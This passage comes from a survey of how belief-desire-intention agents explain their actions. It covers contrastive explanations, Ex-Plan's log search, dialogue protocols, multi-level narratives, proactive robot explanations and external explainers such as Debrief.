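Designers still build training agents this way. Al Owayyed (2026), in *Interactive Simulation-Based Learning Tools for Training Children's Helpline Counsellors*, describes a virtual child who contacts a helpline by text message, so that volunteers can practise without involving real children. The child's beliefs and desires change during the conversation, and the system can show the trainee what the child said and why the child's behaviour changed. In the latest version, a large language model interprets the trainee's messages and writes the child's replies, while the BDI model still makes the decisions. This makes the conversation more natural, and the system can still report the reasons for the child's behaviour.

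### Explaining by what others believe

An agent's beliefs about the physical situation may not be enough to explain to the trainee why her teammate went into the burning house. The teammate could say "I believed there was a victim inside" whether it disobeyed her or thought she had told it to go in. It also needs to report what it thought she wanted. She can tell that it misunderstood her if it says "I believed you wanted me to go in", and that it disobeyed her if it says "I believed you wanted me to wait, but I also believed there was a victim inside".

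Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2009) found a reason to add it to agents when they asked instructors what explanations would be useful to trainees. The instructors suggested including other people's perspectives when explaining actions with important consequences for others.

In one of the group's examples, a trainee responds slowly to an alarm because the incident is serious and she wants to choose a good strategy. Her virtual teammates take the delay to mean that there is no hurry, so they prepare slowly too. Afterwards they can explain that they believed she did not think the incident was serious. That belief was wrong, but the explanation is faithful because they acted on it. She also learns how her silence looked to teammates waiting for orders, which she would not learn from an account of the fire.

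*Modeling agents with a theory of mind* (2009) compares two ways to build an agent that reasons about others, each named after an account of how people understand one another. According to theory-theory, people apply general rules about how beliefs and goals lead to actions, so an agent built this way needs a set of such rules. According to simulation theory, people imagine themselves in the other person's position and see what they would do, so an agent built this way runs its own reasoning on the beliefs and goals it attributes to someone else. The case study favoured simulation. One likely advantage is that a BDI agent already has an interpreter that turns beliefs and goals into actions, so the programmer does not have to describe the same process again as a set of rules.

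Simulation has a drawback in training, however. People tend to assume that others know what they know, and an agent that reasons about a novice as if the novice had the agent's own plans could make the same mistake. For example, an expert firefighter agent might expect a trainee to call for an ambulance when she does not know that she should.

Harbers later extended the explanations to include the agent's predictions of what the trainee would do. The agent could then say that it had not called an ambulance because it expected the trainee to call one. If she had never thought of calling, the explanation would show her why nobody did and what her teammate had expected of her.

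## The view that an explanation must also give preferences and say why not something else

The fixed patterns of Harbers and colleagues can explain why the coffee agent wanted a staff card, but not why it took its own instead of borrowing a colleague's or going to the shop. People surprised by an action usually expected a different one, so an explanation that leaves out the alternatives may not address what puzzled them.

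In 2021, Winikoff and colleagues proposed including valuings in explanations, meaning the likes and preferences that Malle counts as reasons alongside beliefs and desires. In Winikoff and colleagues' BDI agents, a valuing is a preference for the option the agent took over another available option. In 2026, Winikoff extended the method to questions of the form "why did you do this instead of that?"

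### How the algorithm collects reasons

Both versions take a goal-plan tree and an execution trace, and return a set of explanatory factors. Each factor is one goal, belief or valuing. In the 2026 version, five rules produce the factors for an action:

1. **Goals:** every node above the action that is not a choice node.
2. **Preconditions:** whatever had to be true for the agent to perform the action and those before it in the trace, except what an earlier step was bound to have brought about.
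3. **Conditions on the path:** the condition on the action itself and on each node above it.
4. **Options ruled out:** at each "one" node above the action, the failed condition of every option the agent could not take.
5. **Valuings:** at each of those "one" nodes, a preference for the option taken over every other option whose condition held.

The first rule leaves out choice nodes because the option below them is more informative. For example, "I wanted coffee from the kitchen" already implies "I wanted coffee". It also skips inserted goals such as `getStaffCard`, so nobody has to decide for each action whether to look one level up or two.

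The exception in the second rule removes conditions that the agent satisfied through earlier steps. The agent has to be at the shop to get coffee there, but walking to the shop ensures that, so the explanation doesn't mention it. The explanation still includes having money, because no earlier step supplied it.

We can apply the rules to the earlier run, in which the agent took its own card, Ann was out, and both the shop and a colleague's card were available. Of the three goals above the action `getOwnCard`, getting a staff card and getting coffee are choice nodes, which leaves getting kitchen coffee. The second and third rules both return the belief that the agent had its own card, which counts once. The third rule also returns the belief that a staff card was available.

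That leaves the two "one" nodes. At the top of the tree, Ann's absence ruled out the office, and the agent passed over the shop. Lower down, it passed over the colleague's card. In Winikoff's notation, where D is a desire (a goal), B a belief and V a valuing with the preferred option on the right, the full explanation is:

```
D: getKitchenCoffee
B: ownCard
B: staffCardAvailable
B: not AnnInOffice
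V: getOthersCard < getOwnCard
V: getShopCoffee < getKitchenCoffee
```

A tree may also contain two other types of choice node. At a "sone" node, the agent considers its options in a fixed order and takes the first one whose condition holds. The explanation then cites the failed conditions of the earlier options, but no valuings. At an "xone" node, the conditions exclude one another, such as "the battery is low" and "the battery is not low". The condition of the option taken implies that the others failed, so the explanation cites nothing further.

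The designer's choice of node type determines whether the explanation includes a preference. If the choice of card were a "sone" node with the agent's own card first, the agent would take the same card in the same circumstances, but the explanation would no longer include its preference for its own card. Jason chooses plans in this way, so Winikoff and colleagues generate valuings in *AgentSpeaX* only when they have extra information about preferences.

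The 2021 version has two more kinds of factor, which the 2026 formulas leave out. One is a link from the action being explained to a later action that depends on it, as in "I went to the kitchen in order to get coffee there". Links can also form chains, or connect whole goals whose conditions the program computes from the steps below them.

The other factor is a failed attempt. When the agent finds Ann gone and goes to the shop instead, Winikoff and colleagues have it explain that it had money, preferred good coffee to bad, and had tried and failed to get coffee from Ann's machine. Without this factor, the algorithm could treat Ann's office as an available option that the agent had passed over, and would then report a preference for the shop over the office, even though the agent had tried the office first.

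### What makes one option better than another

A user who hears that the agent preferred the kitchen to the shop may well ask why. To answer her, the designer can annotate each option with its value effects, which are the features of its outcome that matter to the agent. In the coffee tree these are quality, cost and distance, and the distance depends on where the agent starts. The designer also specifies how important each feature is.

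Winikoff and colleagues give an algorithm that turns these annotations into English. If quality matters most and nothing can outweigh it, the agent says it chose the shop because it has the best coffee. If other features can outweigh quality, the agent can explain a trip to the kitchen by saying the coffee there is worse but cheaper and closer. This explanation is more useful than stating only a preference, because the user can work out what might change the agent's choice, such as a cheaper shop.

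The wording can still be one-sided. In another of their examples, quality and price are equally important, distance matters less, and the agent starts near the shop. The agent says it prefers the shop because the shop is better on quality and distance. This is true, but it leaves out that the shop is worst on price, which matters as much as quality.

The annotations come from earlier work on how an agent should choose. In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues describe a simplified care robot that orders and serves meals. Its plans are annotated with numbers for their effects on values such as the user's health, wealth and desires. Choosing pizza adds 20 to the satisfaction of the user's desires, compared with 10 for a frozen meal and 5 for toast. But eating the pizza subtracts 5 from health, while the frozen meal adds 10.

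The robot also keeps a target for each value and a current level, which falls over time if nothing raises it. It calculates how much a value matters at the moment as follows:

importance = salience × f(target − current level)

Salience is how relevant the value is to the current goal, and f is a function the designer chooses, for example one that ignores small shortfalls. A robot that has served healthy meals all week may therefore order pizza on Saturday, although it would have refused on Monday. An external program, a constraint solver, uses these figures to find the best combination of plans, which the robot then follows.

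This robot chooses by comparing values, so when it says that it preferred pizza, it is reporting part of its own calculation. The explanation algorithm doesn't require such a calculation and can infer a preference merely because two options were available and the agent took one. Participants in two surveys tended to favour explanations with valuings, but that doesn't make the inference correct.

### Narrowing the answer to one alternative

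Six factors are a lot to hear about a staff card. The user may only want to know why the agent didn't borrow one. Researchers call the alternative she has in mind the foil, and an explanation limited to what separates the action from the foil a contrastive explanation. Winikoff treats the words "instead of" as a filter on the full explanation:

| Factors | Full explanation | Explanation with a foil |
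|---|---|---|
| Goals | All non-choice nodes above the action | Only those that are not also above the foil |
| Preconditions | Those of the action and of earlier actions | Those of the action only |
| Conditions on the path | On the action and every node above it | On the action and the nodes above it that are not also above the foil |
| Options ruled out, and valuings | At every "one" node above the action | At the node where the paths to the action and the foil divide, and at "one" nodes between there and the action |

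The filter removes any goal or condition that the action and the foil share, because a shared factor cannot explain why the agent did one and not the other. It keeps the node where their paths divide, even though that node is above both, because that is where the agent chose between them.

If the user asks why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, the paths divide at `getStaffCard`. The explanation leaves out kitchen coffee, the availability of a staff card, Ann's absence and the preference for the kitchen over the shop, because they all concern nodes higher up. It keeps only that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it rather than borrow one.

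Winikoff justifies the filter on preconditions differently, by appealing to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, such as being relevant and saying no more than necessary. A user who asks about a particular action implies that it was the first one to surprise her, so she presumably accepts whatever the agent did before it.

Suppose a user asks why the agent went to the kitchen. The full explanation has five factors: the agent wanted kitchen coffee, a staff card was available, Ann was out, the agent preferred the kitchen to the shop, and it had its own card, which it needed for the earlier step of getting a card. If the user asks why it went to the kitchen instead of the shop, the explanation leaves out the last factor.

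Ann's absence has no bearing on the choice between the kitchen and the shop, so it doesn't belong in that answer. The formulas include it because, at the "one" node where the paths divide, they add a factor for every option the agent didn't take, not just the foil. At a "sone" node, Winikoff does remove the options that come before the foil in the order. A similar restriction at "one" nodes would make this answer shorter and more relevant.

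How much the filter removes also depends on where the foil is in the tree. If the user asks why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop, the paths divide at the top, and the formulas return all six factors of the full explanation. The reduction from six to two came from a foil right next to the action.

### When the user names no alternative

People often leave the foil out. "Why did you get your own card?" may mean "instead of borrowing one" or "instead of going to the shop", and the program can't tell which. Winikoff's solution is to find every valid foil, work out the contrastive explanation for each, and combine them:

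explanation(X, no stated foil) = union of explanation(X instead of F) over all valid foils F

The combined answer omits a factor only if it is irrelevant to every valid foil. This rule is cautious because the answer covers the user's question as long as her foil is among the valid ones, but it may remove very little. In the coffee example, the valid foils for taking the card are borrowing one, walking to Ann's office and walking to the shop. All six factors are relevant to the foil of walking to the shop, so the combined answer is no shorter than the full explanation.

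Intuitively, a foil is valid if the agent could have done it in place of the action but didn't. Checking this directly would require searching through other ways the run could have gone, so Winikoff uses a simpler test on the tree. The lowest node above both the action and the foil must be a choice node, and each must be a possible first action of its own option. Paying at the shop is not a valid foil for taking the card, because the agent would have to walk to the shop first.

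The test also excludes some questions that people would naturally ask. The agent gets a card before it walks to the kitchen, so the walk can never be the first action of the kitchen option. Under the definition, the walk therefore has no valid foils, not even walking to the shop. The formulas still return the four factors above when the user names the shop. But if she just asks "Why did you go to the kitchen?", there are no contrastive explanations to combine, and the program would have to give the full explanation instead.

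This makes some sense, because the agent had already chosen the kitchen when it took the card. A user who knows the tree would ask about the card, but the explanation is meant to help a user who only noticed the agent walking down the corridor, and she will ask about that.

### How much shorter the answers are

Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees to measure how much the filter shortens explanations in general. He based their dimensions on a 22-node tree that Broekens and colleagues had built for a pancake-making agent. Each tree had at least 20 nodes and at most five levels. Every goal had between two and five children, and each node below the top level had an even chance of being an action.

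For each action in a tree, his program created a trace in which the agent performed it. The program made the conditions leading to that action true and, at "one" nodes, chose at random whether the other options' conditions held. It then counted the factors in the full explanation and in the contrastive explanation for each valid foil.

Contrastive explanations were shorter than full ones, and the difference grew with the length of the full explanation. Once the full explanation had more than about 10 factors, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly the same. This makes sense because a full explanation collects factors from every level of the tree and from every earlier action, so it grows with the size of the tree and the length of the run. The contrastive filter removes the earlier actions and everything above the point where the paths divide.

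The random trees may exaggerate the difference. In Winikoff's published code, each action has its own precondition, and no action's effects can satisfy another's precondition. The full explanation of a late action therefore includes the preconditions of all the actions before it. In a real program, earlier steps would satisfy some of these, as walking to the shop does, so the full explanation would be shorter.

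He also tried two trees he had not generated, an elevator controller and a logistics application from a competition for BDI programs, and found substantial reductions in both. The reductions are therefore not limited to random trees, although their size in a particular application will depend on how the designer has arranged the goals.

The test covers only questions with a stated foil, so it does not measure the length of the combined answer when the user names no foil. In the coffee example, the combined answer is no shorter in that case. The test also counts factors without measuring whether they are the right ones. In a separate experiment, Winikoff tested how the shorter answers affected people.

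### Finding the event that blocked the alternative

From Winikoff's answer, a user can learn that the agent didn't go to the office because it believed Ann was out, but not what led it to believe that. *Ex-Plan*, by Davies and Esfandiari, searches back through the agent's log for the event that caused the belief. It uses an AgentSpeak program's plans as the agent loaded them, so it doesn't need a goal-plan tree.

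Their main example is a household robot whose owner asks for a beer. The robot goes to the fridge, finds no beer and orders some online. The owner wants to know why it ordered beer instead of getting one from the fridge. In slightly simplified form, these are the two relevant plans:

```
+!has(owner,beer) : not has(beer) & available(beer,fridge) & at(fridge)
    <- open(fridge); get(beer); !has(owner,beer).

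+!has(owner,beer) : at(fridge) & not available(beer,fridge)
    <- order(beer,5).
```

The relevant part of the log, with the number of the reasoning cycle on the left, amounts to this:

```
1   starts to believe that there is beer in the fridge
3   owner asks for beer
4   moves towards the fridge
8   starts to believe that it is at the fridge
8   stops believing that there is beer in the fridge
8   selects the ordering plan
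8   orders beer
```

Ex-Plan first identifies the plan that produced the action. If the log links the action to a plan, Ex-Plan uses that link. Otherwise it searches backwards for the most recent plan selection that belongs to the same intention. Here it finds the ordering plan.

Next, Ex-Plan searches the plan library for plans that contain the foil, `get(beer)`, and finds only the fetching plan. If there were several, it would choose the one whose preconditions (the trigger and the context condition) were most like those of the actual plan, on the assumption that the user is thinking of the alternative closest to what happened. One possible measure of similarity is the number of preconditions the two plans share divided by the number of different preconditions they have between them.

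It then takes the preconditions of the foil plan and removes those that the actual plan also has:

difference = preconditions(foil plan) − preconditions(actual plan)

Davies and Esfandiari give the result as a single condition, that beer is available in the fridge. Strictly, the formula also returns the condition that the robot is not already holding a beer, which appears only in the fetching plan. That condition was true, so it could not have stopped the robot from using the plan.

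Finally, for each of these conditions, Ex-Plan searches the log for the last event before the plan selection that made it false. In the beer example, this event happened in cycle 8, when the robot stopped believing that there was beer in the fridge. The output is a short trail from that event to the selection of the ordering plan and then to the order. If the log has enough detail, Ex-Plan can extend the trail back to the plan that changed the belief.

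Davies and Esfandiari point out that Winikoff's method would reach much the same conclusion in this case. They work out a full explanation with four factors, which the foil reduces to the belief that no beer was available. Ex-Plan adds when that belief changed. This could help an owner who put beer in the fridge that morning, since she would learn that the robot had believed there was beer until it reached the fridge.

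Ex-Plan also allows the foil to come anywhere in the body of a plan, while Winikoff's test of validity requires it to be a possible first action. The robot has to open the fridge before it can take a beer, so `get(beer)` would fail Winikoff's test. But an owner is much more likely to ask why the robot didn't get a beer than why it didn't open the fridge.

### What Ex-Plan needs and where it stops

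Davies and Esfandiari tested Ex-Plan on two other small programs. One controls a cleaning robot that skips the dining room because of heavy foot traffic and cleans the kitchen instead. The dining room plan has two conditions that the kitchen plan lacks: the room must be next on the list and must not be crowded. For each condition, Ex-Plan finds an event that made it false. The two events are not independent, however, because the news about the crowd led the robot to change which room was next.

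In the other program, a car turns left instead of right at a junction after receiving a traffic report. The plan for turning right requires the belief that right is the chosen route, and Ex-Plan correctly finds the moment the car dropped that belief. But "I turned left because I was no longer planning to turn right" explains little. The passenger needs to hear about the traffic, which is one step further back in the chain of causes. Whether Ex-Plan reaches it depends on how the programmer wrote the conditions and whether the log connects the report to the change of route.

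The three programs show that the method works as intended on cases its developers chose. They ran on MicroASL, a small framework that executes AgentSpeak-style plans and produces suitable logs. The tests involved no users.

To work elsewhere, Ex-Plan needs a time-ordered log of plan selections, actions, and changes to beliefs and goals. It must be able to tell which plan produced each action, and the plan library must not change after the agent starts. Ex-Plan can also miss beliefs that the agent derives by rules. For example, if a robot concludes that a room is dirty whenever it contains debris, the log may record the debris but not the conclusion, so Ex-Plan would find no event at which "dirty" became true or false.

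The actual plan and the foil plan must also be direct alternatives. Suppose the user asks the coffee agent why it got its own card instead of going to the shop. The plan to get a card serves the subgoal `getStaffCard`, while the plan to go to the shop serves the higher goal `getCoffee`. Comparing their preconditions would reveal little, because the agent made the relevant choice earlier, when it decided on the kitchen. Winikoff's method can answer this question because the tree shows where the two paths divide.

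Users also have to supply the foil themselves. Davies and Esfandiari leave open-ended questions to future work and suggest that a later version could propose foils from the other plans that were available at the time.

Ex-Plan has the most trouble when nothing blocked the foil. Suppose the user asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's. The plan for borrowing a card differs in requiring an available colleague, but a colleague was available, so there is no blocking event to find. Winikoff's algorithm would cite the agent's preference for its own card, which is a better answer if the agent really compared the two. If the agent's interpreter took the first usable plan in the file, there was no preference to report. Davies and Esfandiari conclude that the platform would have to record why it selected each plan, whether because of file order, a priority or some other way of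 breaking ties.

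## The view that explanation is a conversation fitted to the user

Winikoff's algorithm and Ex-Plan both give the same answer to everyone who asks the same question, but people can ask it for different reasons. Suppose the coffee agent walks to the shop because it has no staff card, and two people ask why it didn't go to the kitchen. One saw it with a card that morning, so "I have no staff card" gives her the fact she was missing. The other doesn't know that the kitchen machine needs a card, so the same answer doesn't explain the agent's choice to him.

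In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) studied planning programs, which work out a sequence of actions from a description of a task. They criticise explanations given only in the system's own terms, calling them a "soliloquy". In their view, explaining a plan means suggesting changes to the person's model of the task until the plan is the best one according to that model too. For a BDI agent, this means bringing the user's picture of its beliefs and plans into line with the agent's own record of them.

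People usually close such gaps by talking. Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, point out that human explainers skip what they think the listener already knows, and that the listener's questions lead them to explain what she doesn't.

### The "why did you do that?" button

A simpler system from 2019 lets the user steer by clicking. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, built a prototype for agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI language. It records a trace of the run and links each event to an earlier one that accounts for it:

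- The agent performed an action because it had selected a plan containing that action.
- It selected the plan because it believed the plan's context condition and because a goal or a new belief had triggered the plan.
- It held a belief because it had perceived something, because a plan had added the belief, or because the programmer had supplied it at the start.

Following these links could take the user back to the start of the program. By default, the explanation stops at the reason for selecting a plan or creating an intention, and the user can click on part of the answer to go further. For example, a robot that lifts rubble explains that it believed it was at position (5,5), and clicking on that belief shows its source. The trace also numbers the agent's intentions, so that the prototype doesn't explain an action in one intention by a plan the agent chose for another.

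The prototype also uses a dictionary, written for each application, to turn program terms into English. Koeman and colleagues tried the prototype on an unmanned aircraft that chooses a route between the legs of an oil rig. Its developers thought the explanations would be useful to the experts who operate such aircraft, but no operators took part.

The user can only move backwards through the agent's record. She can't say what she expected the agent to do, because the prototype leaves out "why not" questions. The prototype can also fail to explain why the agent chose one plan over another, because Gwendolen by default takes the first applicable plan in the program, and none of the links records that order.

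### Comparing two accounts of a run

Dennis and Oren's dialogue lets the user put forward her own account of the run. Each participant has a trace of what they think happened. The traces may differ because the participants assume different plans, priorities, starting beliefs or perceptions. If one participant is the agent, its trace is correct, so finding a difference reveals a mistake in the user's understanding of the agent.

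The method uses a small language called SimpleBDI. Each plan has a condition, a list of changes to the agent's beliefs, at most one action and a priority. Goals are simply beliefs of a special form. The dialogue starts when one participant asks why the agent did or did not perform an action at a particular time. From then on, these are the main moves:

| Move | Permitted replies |
|---|---|
| Ask why an action did not happen | Say that it did, or ask why it should have |
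| Ask why an action happened | Say that it didn't, or name the plan that produced it |
| Name the plan selected at a certain time | Accept it, ask why, name a different plan, or say that the plan is not in one's library |
| Name a different plan | The same replies, or say that the first plan has priority |
| Ask why the agent selected a plan | State that each belief in its condition held, and for how long |
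| State that a belief held | Accept it, ask why, or state that the belief did not hold |
| State that a belief did not hold | Accept it or ask why |
| Ask why a belief did or did not hold | Cite a perception, or name the plan that added or removed the belief |

Each participant also keeps a second, initially empty trace of what the other has revealed, and compares it with their own to find disagreements.

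In one example, a rover has to drive to a waypoint, continue to a site and drill for a sample, but it stops at the waypoint. The user asks why it didn't make the second move at time 17, and the rover asks why it should have. She names the plan for that move, which she thinks it selected at time 16. When the rover asks why, she goes through the plan's three conditions. The rover agrees that it had been at the waypoint since time 14 and that reaching the site had been its goal since time 11. She also thinks the terrain had been safe since time 6, but the rover replies that the terrain had been unsafe since time 15. She asks why, and it answers that it perceived this then. The dialogue ends there because a perception comes from outside the program, so nothing in the trace can explain it further.

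In a second example, a robot inspects a storage site whose walls and barrels are both due for a check, and the user asks why it didn't inspect the walls. The robot names the plan it chose, and she names the plan she expected. She then says that the wall plan has priority, and the dialogue ends. The robot can now detect her mistake, because the two plans have equal priority in its library, but she can't. Dennis and Oren leave it to another part of the system to tell her. She might also want to know why the robot chose the barrels. SimpleBDI chooses at random between plans of equal priority, but the dialogue has no move for explaining this.

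### What the proofs cover

Dennis and Oren prove that a participant can always reply to an open question and that every dialogue ends. Dialogues end because each reply either closes a question or leads to an earlier point in the run, and the run has a beginning. The rover dialogue, for example, moves from time 17 to 16 and then to 15.

They also prove that the method can find the cause of a disagreement. If the two traces differ over which action the agent took at some time, some permitted dialogue ends at the plan, priority or perception responsible. If the traces are identical, the participants will not find a disagreement in any dialogue. When there are several differences, the participants may find only one of them in a single dialogue, so they may have to update their beliefs and start again.

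These results assume that both participants have a full trace and apply the rules of SimpleBDI correctly. A person may forget a belief or fail to notice that a plan applies, and few users have a plan library in mind. In all the dialogues Dennis and Oren generated, the "human" was a second program. In the rover example, it names a plan with three conditions and gives the time at which each became true. The proofs therefore show that two programs can locate a difference between their traces, but not that a person could do the same by talking to a program.

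### One log for three kinds of reader

Most users will need a simpler account than a trace. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that fits explanations to the user's role instead of her individual beliefs. It turns the log of a Jason agent into a list of plain sentences, called a narrative, at one of three levels: implementation for programmers, design for software designers and domain for end users. The reader picks an event from the narrative and asks for its cause.

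Their example is the beer robot again, now with a daily limit on how much beer it may serve. When the owner reaches the limit and asks for another, the refusal looks roughly like this at each level:

| Level | The event | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The robot refused to deliver the beer. | The daily limit did not allow the request. |
| Design | The robot told the owner `too_much(beer)`. | It intended to handle the failure of the goal `has(owner,beer)` with the plan `too_much_beer`. |
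| Implementation | The action `.send(owner,tell,msg(M))` finished. | The agent had the goal `has(owner,beer)`. |

At the implementation level, a simple rule explains an event by linking it to the goal behind its intention. By this rule, the robot refused the owner a beer because it had the goal of the owner having a beer. This is true, since the goal started the events that led to the refusal, but it leaves out the limit on beer. A programmer can find the limit elsewhere in the narrative, which also lists the plans the agent considered and their conditions. At the design level, the plan name `too_much_beer` suggests the reason, but the working prototype labels the plan `p__3`.

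The program builds each event in a higher-level narrative from a pattern of events at the level below. For example, selecting a plan and creating an intention together become the design-level event "new intention". Yan and colleagues require explanations at neighbouring levels to agree. If one event explains another in the designer's narrative, the log events that make up the first must explain those that make up the second. Without this requirement, a simplified explanation could include a cause that the detailed one does not support.

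The rules Yan and colleagues give don't fully meet this requirement. The design level explains an action by a new intention, which includes the selection of a plan, while the implementation level explains the same action only by a goal. They describe the implementation-level rule as a simple example that could be improved. Making it cite the selected plan as well would reduce the mismatch.

Only the domain level would give the owner the information she wants, and the prototype doesn't include it. To build that level, developers would have to work out with experts which events matter to users, what causes them and how to recognise them in the log. The summary *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) still leaves this to future work. The prototype also can't answer "why not" questions, and the 2025 article reports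 no tests with users.

### When to explain without being asked

All these systems explain themselves only when somebody asks. A household robot could instead explain itself when it is about to do something surprising. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a robot to move used cups from the table to the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it.

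They surveyed 33 students, researchers and academic staff about six such situations in a kitchen. Each participant saw a picture of the room and the robot and read about at least three of the situations. For each situation, participants said whether they wanted an explanation and rated, from 1 to 5, their surprise and the usefulness of six possible explanations.

People who were more surprised were more likely to want an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). If half the people at one level of surprise wanted an explanation, we would expect about 77 per cent to want one at the next level. The analysis used 120 responses from the 33 people. Responses from the same person are likely to be similar, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow.

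The six explanations differed widely in average usefulness:

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| Key contextual factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| A high-level goal | 1.59 |
| A specific action | 1.53 |

The key contextual factors are the beliefs or context conditions behind the robot's current plan. In the cup example, the main one is that the dishwasher is closed. The low score for a high-level goal makes sense, because the user gave the robot its task and already knows the goal, but doesn't know why it went to the dishwasher first. The gap between the two highest scores is much smaller, and Wang and colleagues report no test of whether it could be due to chance. The participants only read about the robot, so the survey can't show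 how they would feel about explanations that interrupted their cooking.

Based on these results, Wang and colleagues wrote two algorithms for robots programmed in Jason. The first decides when to explain. For each action, it keeps a set of actions that the user expects to come next:

```
for each pair of consecutive actions (a, b) in a new plan:
    if b is not in expected_next(a):
        mark b for explanation
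        add b to expected_next(a)
```

If the sets start empty, the robot explains every new pair of actions once and then assumes that the user expects it. A programmer can fill in obvious pairs beforehand, such as opening a door and going through it. Each user can have separate sets, so the robot need not tell the person who asked for a clean kitchen why it is going there, though it might need to tell someone else in the house.

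As written, the algorithm compares only actions within the same plan, so it never checks a plan's first action. Going to the dishwasher may well be the first action of the plan for opening it. To catch that surprise, the robot would also have to compare that action with the last action it took before starting the plan.

The second algorithm decides what to say:

1. It collects the context conditions of the current plan and of every plan above it in the same intention.
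2. Starting from the surprising action, it looks ahead for the first action that will change one of those conditions.
3. It returns the conditions and the actions up to that point.

For the cups, one condition is the belief that the dishwasher is closed, and opening the door is the action that changes this. The robot can therefore say something like "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going over to open it." The published formula omits the current plan's own condition, but the description and the example both need it.

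If no later action changes any of the conditions, the algorithm returns the whole rest of the plan, which could be long. The algorithm also leaves out the options the robot did not choose. Wang and colleagues tried the algorithms in a simulated household but not with users, so the survey supports the intended kind of explanation, not the program's output.

### Who has to do the searching

One objection to dialogue is that the user has to find the explanation herself. The rover's user had to defend a plan and three conditions to learn that the terrain was unsafe. If she had asked Ex-Plan why the rover stayed put instead of making its second move, Ex-Plan could have searched the log for the event that ruled the move out and given her the answer at once. A user also has to know what to ask, and someone who has never heard of staff cards won't ask whether the coffee agent has one.

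Dennis and Oren accept part of this objection. They say that their method can produce many digressions that seem redundant to people, and that they chose their two printed examples from a large number because those two made intuitive sense. They propose a strategy in which a participant asks "why" only about actions, plans and beliefs that conflict with their own trace, and they prove that a reply is still always possible under these stricter rules. This saves steps, but the user still needs a trace of her own to compare with the agent's.

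The system could do the searching instead. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes how a planning program can look for information that, once added to the user's model, would make the program's plan the best one in that model too. The program needs an estimate of the user's beliefs to do this. Wang and colleagues' sets of expected actions are a very simple estimate of this kind, since they cover what she expects the robot to do but not why.

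Even with a good estimate, the program may find several explanations that work equally well. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that one method chooses the smallest change to the user's model, but that several changes may tie for smallest, and users don't value them equally. For example, "the kitchen machine is broken" and "the shop is giving away coffee today" might each explain the agent's trip to the shop. A user on her way to the kitchen would rather hear about the machine, and she can say so in a conversation.

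Some information is important enough that the agent should volunteer it. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) extends a BDI language so that a human teammate can see whether each task is pending, active, successful or failed. The agent also estimates its progress by comparing the number of steps it has taken with the length of its current path. If it fails three steps into a four-step path and switches to a five-step one, its progress might drop from 75 to 40 per cent. The teammate can see from the drop that something has gone wrong, but not what caused it.

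For events that need attention, the designer writes rules that give the agent a new task whenever it holds a certain belief. In an example from Archibald and colleagues, a drone with a faulty engine lands, and its belief that it has parked triggers a task to send its position to the teammate. They used a model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach, to confirm that the belief always leads to this task. The user doesn't have to search for anything, as long as the designer foresaw what she would need to know.

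An agent can also volunteer too much. In some of Winikoff's tests, a full explanation was worse than none. A household robot could offer one sentence when it is about to do something surprising and leave the user to ask for more. Wang and colleagues' algorithms can produce that sentence, but the user can't ask follow-up questions. Koeman and colleagues' button allows follow-up questions, but only after the user has asked the first one. A designer could combine the two, perhaps with a language model to interpret questions in ordinary English. The user would still have to ask about anything the robot wrongly assumed she expected, but she would no longer need to reconstruct its plans first.

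## The view that the explanation can come from outside the decision process

A household robot that runs on a neural network may have no plans or context conditions to base an explanation on, but its owner will still want to know why it went to the dishwasher. Winikoff's algorithm and Ex-Plan can't explain this, because both work from plans the agent itself used. A separate program, an explainer, might be able to, by monitoring the robot's behaviour and describing it in terms of goals and beliefs, whether or not the robot has any.

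Even an agent with plans may lack the knowledge that a good explanation needs. *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, by Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues, gives the example of simulated soldiers who throw a grenade into a room before they enter it. They throw it because it is the next step in their procedure, but a trainee wants to know why the procedure includes that step. It is there because a grenade suppresses enemy fire. A recruit who had learned the drill by rote couldn't tell her this either, and an instructor would have to. In Malle's terms, the instructor would be giving the causal history of the soldiers' behaviour and not their reasons, so the explainer should not present it as something the soldiers thought.

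Core, Lane and colleagues (2006), in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, add a practical argument for a separate explainer. People who build explainers usually have little control over the simulated characters, because somebody else has already designed or built them. Developers can also reuse much of a separate explainer for the next simulation.

### Rerunning a pilot's decision

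*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, the component that answered questions about simulated fighter pilots. The pilots ran on Soar, a system for building programs according to a theory of human cognition. More than 6,000 rules fired in a typical run, so listing them all would have hidden the reason for a decision among programming details. Debrief instead stored the situation in which the pilot made each decision and later worked out which parts of that situation had mattered.

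Harbers and colleagues criticised Debrief for inferring a pilot's beliefs without access to them. By Johnson's account, the beliefs came from a record, and Debrief inferred only which of them had led to the decision. A developer specified which facts in the pilot's memory an explanation might need and which decisions Debrief should be able to explain. When a user asked about one of those decisions, Debrief did the following:

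1. It recalled the situation at the time.
2. It ran the pilot's own decision rules on a copy of that situation, disconnected from the flight simulator, to check that they produced the same decision.
3. It removed one fact and ran the rules again. If the pilot now did something else, that fact had mattered.
4. It repeated this for the other facts. If a fact that mattered was a complex object, such as an enemy aircraft, it tested each of the object's properties in the same way.

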